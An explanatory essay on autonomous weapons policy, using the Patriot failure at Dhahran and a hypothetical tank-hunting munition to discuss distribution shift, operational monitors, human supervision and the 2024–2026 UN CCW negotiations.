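Soldiers can exceed a limit without knowing it, even when the condition is easy to measure. In the 1991 Gulf War, the software of the Patriot air defence system had a small timing error that grew the longer a battery ran without a restart. According to GAO's 1992 investigation, Israeli data had shown a loss of accuracy after eight hours of continuous use. The Patriot project office warned users about very long run times but did not say what counted as very long. By 25 February, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours. It searched the wrong part of the sky for an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

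The crew could have checked the running time with a clock if someone had told them the limit. An operator who launches the example munition from 20 kilometres away has no similar instrument for checking "open desert" or "no snow". It may be raining where she is while snow settles on higher ground. A limit that seems clear in a legal review may also be hard to apply in some cases, since the tanks might be on a road cleared of snow between white fields.

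Conditions can change after launch, too. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a SIPRI report (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac 2021), points out that people can decide to use force further in advance with an autonomous weapon than with other weapons, based on assumptions about the circumstances at the time of the attack. A shorter flight leaves less time for those assumptions to become false, which is a good reason to limit flight time even if the recogniser's accuracy never changes.

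### Commanders under pressure

Dhahran also shows how a mission can lead crews to use a weapon outside the conditions it was built for. Patriot's designers expected crews to move the system often and run it for only a few hours in one place. Protecting a fixed base against missiles that could arrive at any time gave the crews a strong reason to leave it switched on. GAO found that army officials had assumed users were not running it for so long, so crews could exceed the limit without disobeying an order.

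Limits on a learned system will face similar pressure. A brigade under attack in snow will find it hard to hold back munitions approved only for use in sand. In its counter-drone memorandum, the Pentagon already tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk.

False alarms make an override easier to justify. In the winter deployment, the monitor correctly stops 40% of flights and wrongly stops 2.5%, so 94% of its alarms are right. If the army used the same monitor in early autumn, when only 5% of flights are over snow, it would correctly stop 4% of flights and wrongly stop 4.75%. More than half its alarms would be wrong, even with the same error rates. Crews who learn in autumn that most alarms are false may switch the monitor off before winter, when they need it most.

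An army could reserve the override for a senior officer and require her to record a reason. Investigators could then at least find out who decided to exceed the limit. Boulanin and colleagues consider such traceability one of three conditions for lawful use, along with the ability to foresee a weapon's effects and the ability to limit them. Because the munition destroys itself, its monitor's readings would be lost unless it transmitted them before the dive.

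### A person who can intervene

The usual safeguard for cases the written limits miss is a human supervisor, who watches the camera image and cancels the attack if she sees a civilian vehicle such as a harvester. This can work very well if she has enough time, a clear picture and a working radio link.

Often she will not. Suppose the munition starts its dive 600 metres from the target and flies at 60 metres a second. She has ten seconds to receive the picture, recognise the mistake and send a command. If she supervises eight munitions, and each starts its dive at a random moment during the same ten minutes, the chance that no two dives begin within ten seconds of each other is

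(1 − 7 × 10 / 600)⁸ = 0.37.

The operator would have to judge two attacks at once about 63% of the time. A slower dive or fewer munitions would help, and a tester can measure how much by running the trial with real operators.

More time does not help if the information is poor. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide, but they relied on software that had already classified the aircraft as a missile.

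An army wants autonomy partly because the enemy jams its radios, so the supervisor will tend to lose contact with the weapon in the places where it is most useful. If the weapon aborts whenever the radio link fails, the enemy can defeat it by jamming. If it carries on, the supervisor can no longer protect anyone, and reviewers should not count her as a safeguard when approving the weapon for those places.

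Some governments reject constant supervision. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation at the UN talks called it impossible to put into practice and said that it contradicted the very notion of autonomy. That seems right for a weapon that has to work without radio contact, so control over such a weapon has to depend more on the limits set before launch.

### Whether limits are enough

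Boulanin and colleagues trace much of the legal disagreement to two views of the law of war. On one view, the law regulates effects, so an army may use any combination of people and machines as long as the expected and actual results are lawful. On the other, the law also requires people to make certain judgements themselves. Someone who holds the first view could accept the munition once its limits and monitor had made wrong strikes rare enough, but someone who holds the second would still ask who judged the danger to civilians in a particular attack, even at a 99.9% success rate.

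The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people. It supports a rule against using an autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law of war requires. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, because they might strike civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering.

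The ban on targeting people and the restriction to military objects would barely affect the example munition, because it is designed to attack only tanks. They would not reduce the danger to a harvester that the munition's recogniser mistakes for a tank. Only the rule about anticipating effects bears on distribution shift, so its wording matters a great deal.

The delegation that rejected constant supervision also argued that legal assessments are made in advance, based on what people can know at the time, and do not require perfect prediction. It cited the standard of a weapon's normal or expected use. The ICRC's proposal does not require perfect prediction either, since it would require only what the law of war already does. The two sides are closer on this point than their speeches suggest, but they still differ on who should decide how much prediction is enough and whether a new treaty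 should specify it.

Russia says that existing law is sufficient. At a September 2026 meeting to prepare for the November conference, its delegate said he saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The UN General Assembly has reaffirmed in a resolution that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with the law of war. Members on both sides can accept that principle, but it does not specify how to establish that a learned system can comply.

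The case for relying on national limits is strongest for a munition used over empty desert, where a state may have good evidence that the weapon works and a broad ban would remove it for no benefit. The case is weaker where the limits are secret, nobody outside the army checks them, and the only person who could notice a breach is the operator who committed it. A treaty would not help that operator see the snow any better, but it could forbid a government to approve the weapon for places where it has no evidence that the weapon works.

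### What the UN expert group agreed

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 the group met for 30 days to write "elements" of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding.

Under its December 2025 draft, states should conduct legal reviews of the kind that Article 36 describes. They should also review later changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, which would cover retraining the example munition's recogniser. They should test the weapon, including through realistic simulations of its use in operational environments, so that people understand its capabilities and limits. All of this was advice, since the draft used the word "should". In *Box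 IV* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked the group to change the section's opening words to make its contents obligations.

A July 2026 draft went further. According to the ICRC's working paper, it called for testing in realistic *and variable* operational environments and for targeting functions that were adequately predictable and reliable. A programme that had tested its weapon only over desert would have found it difficult to claim to have met this standard.

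The group's chair then weakened one requirement. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he told delegates on 3 September that it was difficult to *ensure* that people understand a weapon, so the new version required only that they *can* understand it. He kept the disputed terms in that section but added explanations, because some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed in the law of war.

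The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development. It blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria's delegate also complained of important deletions and fundamental last-minute changes.

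The adopted report still includes legal review. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said before the adoption that each state would conduct the reviews according to its own obligations. On that reading, the report creates no duty for a state that had none before. The report also still includes measures for the different stages of a weapon's life. The chair described them as resting on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects "in different circumstances". A tester seeking money for flights over farmland could still cite that phrase, although she can no longer cite the word "reliability".

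The chair also recorded what the group meant by a "specific group of targets", distinguishing a formation from a class of targets much as the Pentagon's directive does. He added that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing. An army therefore probably could not take the example munition outside the definition just by limiting its approved use to formations that an operator has chosen.

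### The November 2026 review conference

The convention's parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Human Rights Watch reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 70 of the 128 parties in favour of negotiating. But the convention decides by consensus, so any country can block a proposal.

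The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will have two more years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, though she acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026.

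The ICRC regretted what it called a missed opportunity and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. It pointed out that in October 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations. Their votes do not commit them to any particular rule, and they could still disagree about how predictable a weapon has to be. The General Assembly does not need consensus to pass a resolution, so supporters of a treaty could try to negotiate one there if the expert group fails again. Russia has already called it counterproductive to discuss the subject outside the convention.
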